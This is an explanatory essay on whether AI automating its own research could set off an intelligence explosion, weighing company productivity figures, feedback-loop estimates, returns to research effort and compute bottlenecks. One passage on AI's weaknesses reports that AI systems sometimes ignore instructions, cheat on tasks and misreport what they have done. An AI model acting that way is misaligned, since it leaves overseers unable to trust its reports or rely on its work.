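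Growth driven by factories and robots that build more of themselves would also be much easier to see than rapid progress in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might rapidly get better at AI research without improving at most other work, in which case people outside the AI companies might notice little. People would notice thousands of new power stations and factories. Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of automation to displace workers and change public opinion before growth becomes explosive. Binder thinks factories might at first hire more people, as investors rush to build robots and the prices of physical goods rise. Governments would probably have more time to respond to this kind of growth than to rapid progress inside a data centre.

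The two processes would also give power to different companies and countries. Forethought expects a software explosion to favour whoever already has the most AI chips and the best algorithms, perhaps a single American company. If progress depended on better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence because of their place in the supply chain. If it depended on building many more factories, power would also spread to mining, construction and energy. China and the Gulf states could then play a large part, because they can expand industry quickly. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast conversation with Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to build advanced AI but still come to dominate industry.

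Even if power were spread across more countries at first, that might not last. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before an otherwise equal rival produces four times as much. Binder also expects power to shift within countries. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some influence over them. A government whose robots produced its income and weapons could ignore its people more easily, as some rulers with large oil revenues already do.

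## AI systems that do AI research

AI companies can use AI to develop its successors without waiting for robots or new factories, because most AI research is writing code, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. It is less clear whether they still only make human researchers more productive or have begun to improve their own designer.

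### The share of the work

Earlier technologies had feedback loops too. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, give the example of computer chips, which help engineers design better chips. They think AI may differ in how much it contributes to the next generation of AI. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger part of the research.

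Cunningham and colleagues, who pointed out that almost any technology helps to improve itself, add that AI has long had feedback loops of its own. So neither group thinks a feedback loop is new in itself. Ord also uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range from research that people do almost entirely themselves to research that AI does alone.

AI still differs in kind from design software. Better software leaves the engineer unchanged, but when AI takes over one of the engineer's tasks, the next model to do that task will usually be more capable than the last. For that part of the research, AI meets even Yudkowsky's strict requirement, because the designer itself improves. People do the rest, using AI as a tool. Present AI is therefore both an improving designer and a tool, and the balance between the two is a matter of degree.

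Many models start from the point at which AI does all the research. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate if their share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates how fast it shrinks using measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Tadepalli calculates that each time this horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. If people did half the work today, they would do 20 per cent after one doubling, 8 per cent after two and 3 per cent after three.

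Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so three doublings would take around thirteen months. But more than half of that growth came from more computing power. With a fixed number of chips, three doublings would take over two years. The calculation assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but AI systems fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. It also assumes that real research resembles the 96 test tasks from which Tadepalli took the spread of task lengths.

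### What the companies report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on how much research AI does. It sorted its work on new models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far Claude had automated each one. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check them.

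Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic accepted into its products and tools in January 2025, and over 80 per cent by May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, puts the share above 90 per cent by November. It also reports that OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of their own. If an AI workday accomplished as much as a human one, OpenAI would have nearly seven times the design capacity of its staff alone. An AI workday probably accomplishes less, but nobody has measured how much less.

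The gains at Anthropic look smaller the closer a measure comes to actual progress in AI:

| Measure | Reported increase |
|---|---|
| Code accepted per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times |
| Engineers' own estimate of how much more productive Claude makes them, spring 2026 | About 4 times |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |

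The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but diminishing returns would produce this result. Eight times as much code does not contain eight times as many good ideas, and the good ideas have to share the same chips. The engineers' estimates may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and an influential study of programmers in early 2025 found that AI had made them less productive.

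The last row matters most, and it is new. In September, Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its pace. The twofold figure comes from METR, and Pistillo and colleagues cite it alongside Anthropic's announcement that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". METR says only that the company's internal AI systems are likely contributing to the faster pace. Anthropic has also been hiring people and buying chips, which would have sped up progress anyway. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, that would be a large amplification but not a runaway loop. To show that the loop sustains itself, a company would have to stop adding people and chips and see whether progress kept accelerating.

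People already slow the work down. Anthropic reports that sessions with Claude spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so they could finish up to five times as fast without the waiting. The simplest way to remove the waiting would be to let AI make more decisions. Senior staff still set the direction of research and approve steps that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a large training run. But in one recent Anthropic project, AI designed every experiment, and people did little besides choose the direction. AI's judgement about research is also improving. When Anthropic compared Claude with its researchers on decisions about what to do next, models from 2025 did better half the time, and one from April 2026 did better 64 per cent of the time.

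AI is much weaker at other parts of the job. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues report that in AI companies' own tests, models rarely solved complex debugging problems, though they usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on a well-defined optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster. AI systems also sometimes ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done. An automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, but workshops tend to have lower standards than the main conference.

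### Following an improvement round the loop

A company could hand over 90 per cent of its research to AI and still find that progress slowed down. Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that looks at the whole loop. It follows an improvement through three links:

1. More research effort makes AI algorithms more efficient, so that training a model of a given ability takes less computing power.
2. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models.
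3. More capable models add to research effort.

The strength of a link is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 per cent. The product of the three strengths is the further percentage rise in research effort that a 1 per cent rise produces after one trip round the loop. If the strengths are 1, 0.5 and 3, the product is 1.5, so 1 per cent more research effort leads to another 1.5 per cent, and progress accelerates without outside help. If the product is below 1, each trip adds less than the one before. One very weak link can keep the product below 1 even when the other two are strong.

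The first link is r, the returns to research effort, which already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In the earlier model, doubling the software's efficiency doubled the number of AI researchers, so the other two links multiplied to exactly 1 and r alone determined the outcome.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the links, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The researchers put the first link at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the second, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They base this on the effect of extra computing power in training, assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency is as good as doubling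 the number of chips.

They found almost no direct evidence on the third link, so they worked out how strong it would have to be. If doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, those 4.5 points have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. That takes an increase of about 15 per cent per point. (This is a figure in logarithms; compounded, it is nearly 17 per cent.)

They estimate the actual increase at 9 per cent a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in the meantime Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold increase over the same 16 points.

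Nearly every number in this calculation could be wrong. The engineers were rating Mythos Preview, not the model with the 16-point lead. Research effort also includes chips for experiments, so making engineers four times as productive raises total effort less than fourfold. In a METR survey, technical workers put their gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. Using those figures would lower the increase to between 2 and 4 per cent per point.

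An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose the first eight points made engineers only 20 per cent more productive and the next eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the later points would then have added about 15 per cent, which is roughly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

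The threshold is no more certain. Estimates of how much algorithms improve each year range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, partly because they cover different stages of training and different model sizes. The table shows how the threshold varies with these estimates if everything else stays the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Strength of the first link | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
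| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure they used) | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the last row is right, 9 per cent is already enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would weaken the first link and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation gives some reason to think the loop does not yet sustain itself, but it can't rule out that it does.

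### Returns to research on AI

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI took over all the research, OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. The computers can generate around 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day, and AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. Whether progress would accelerate once AI did all the research depends on r.

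In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with the growth in efficiency. The table includes an estimate from computer chess and Tadepalli's estimate for the cost of running AI systems.

| What researchers were improving | Central estimate of r | Plausible range |
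|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running AI on a fixed task | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it.

Chan and colleagues use the averages from Ho and Whitfill's three fields to work out how fast progress could become. Better software alone currently doubles efficiency about every 4.5 months. With r at about 1.4, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today if nothing else held it back.

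This projection uses a λ of 1.4, although Jones's equation normally limits λ to at most 1. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to believe of a workforce of millions. With λ at 1 and the same r, the speed-up would take nearly two years, which is still very fast. But if r were 0.83, as in chess, each doubling would take longer than the last, and after nine doublings progress would have slowed to little more than a quarter of its starting pace.

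The number of papers is a crude measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, an idea that owes much to computer vision, and a count of papers on language leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would show effort growing more slowly, which would make r higher. But companies were also adding chips throughout the period, so some gains attributed to better ideas may have come from more computing power. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

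According to Tadepalli, better data on how fast efficiency is improving would help more than data on anything else. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. AI companies could probably measure the rate better than outsiders, but they publish little about it.

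Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using figures from a single company, OpenAI. Since late 2022, its spending on computing has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. This gives an r of about 0.95, almost exactly at the threshold. But chips and staff were both growing, whereas in a software-driven explosion only the number of AI researchers would grow, and the chips for their experiments would stay the same.

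### Computing power for experiments

Ho and Whitfill guess that computing accounts for about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research. In a common economic formula, labour then contributes the remaining third, so hiring 1 per cent more researchers raises research effort by a third of a per cent. They therefore warn that limited computing power could cut the returns by two-thirds. That cut would lower the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and the others would fall even further below 1.

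That formula assumes a particular answer to the open question of how far careful thought can replace experiments. A million AI researchers might choose their experiments so well that they need only a few. Or they might produce many promising ideas and then have to wait for chips to test them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, using figures on staff, wages, chips and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If one can easily replace the other, companies should have responded by buying far more computing per researcher.

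For each 1 per cent that wages rose relative to the price of computing, the amount of computing per researcher rose by about 2.6 per cent, so the elasticity of substitution was about 2.6. A value above 1 means that extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing, in which case r above 1 would be enough for an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the important input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing got cheaper. This version gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate can't be distinguished from zero. At zero, experiments and researchers work in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. A software-driven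 explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research went on, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

So the same data support opposite conclusions. There are also only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu applied a single figure for how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training in 2024 to every company and every year. That figure implies that research used a third as much computing as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for its final training runs in 2024. The method still works with the wrong ratio if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

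Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already make useful predictions from very small training runs and could get better at it. But Henry Josephson's group at the University of Chicago reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and validate.

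Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the problem, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them. Suppose a model's capability equals its training computing power multiplied by the level of its algorithms, but raising that level above the amount of computing power adds nothing. With 100 units of computing power, raising the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising them to 1,000 leaves it at 10,000. AI researchers could keep making discoveries, but these would increase capability only once there were more chips, which depend on the slower loops through chip design and factories.

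Even if computing is a real bottleneck, it might not limit software progress immediately. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example using a standard formula in which labour and computing can partly replace each other. In this example, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. At that speed, a decade's worth of progress would take about four months.

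Even with enough chips, each round of the loop would still include the months it takes to train a new model. Companies can shorten a round by improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much improvement this will allow.

### Better at research than at other work

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps with designing AI, from broad capability, which helps with work in general. They use this distinction to explain how AI could get better at AI research without improving as much elsewhere. Only narrow capability is part of the feedback loop. For example, a model that can make training cheaper will help build its successor even if it can't help run a hospital.

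AI systems could become better at AI research than at other work because today's training methods work best where a computer can check the answers. A computer can measure within hours whether a change to a training program makes the program run faster, whereas a biologist testing a drug may wait years for a result that turns out to be ambiguous. For many other skills, companies need examples from people, which are slow to collect.

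AI research could accelerate while AI's usefulness elsewhere improves more and more slowly. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles in four months, then in three, then in two. If the first doubling raises broad capability by 10 per cent, the second by 5 per cent and the third by 2.5 per cent, the average monthly gain falls from 2.5 per cent to about 1.7 and then to 1.25 per cent.

The same thing can happen inside AI research, because AI is better at some parts of it than at others. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, no AI can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly pushes such parts towards their limits and progress then slows until AI can help with the rest. During a spurt, the loop could pass their test for a time and then fail it again. A company might find it hard to tell a spurt from the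 start of an explosion while it is happening.

Some existing evidence is consistent with a gap between research and other work. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast applies only to well-specified tasks, which AI companies can most easily train for. In a survey of more than 5,000 business executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a capable technology can take decades to change how businesses work, as steam and electricity did.

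The gap could also close suddenly. Today's models need far more examples than a person does to learn a new job. If AI systems that were good only at improving algorithms found a way to learn from a few examples, their successors could learn other professions by doing them, and the acceleration would quickly spread to other fields.
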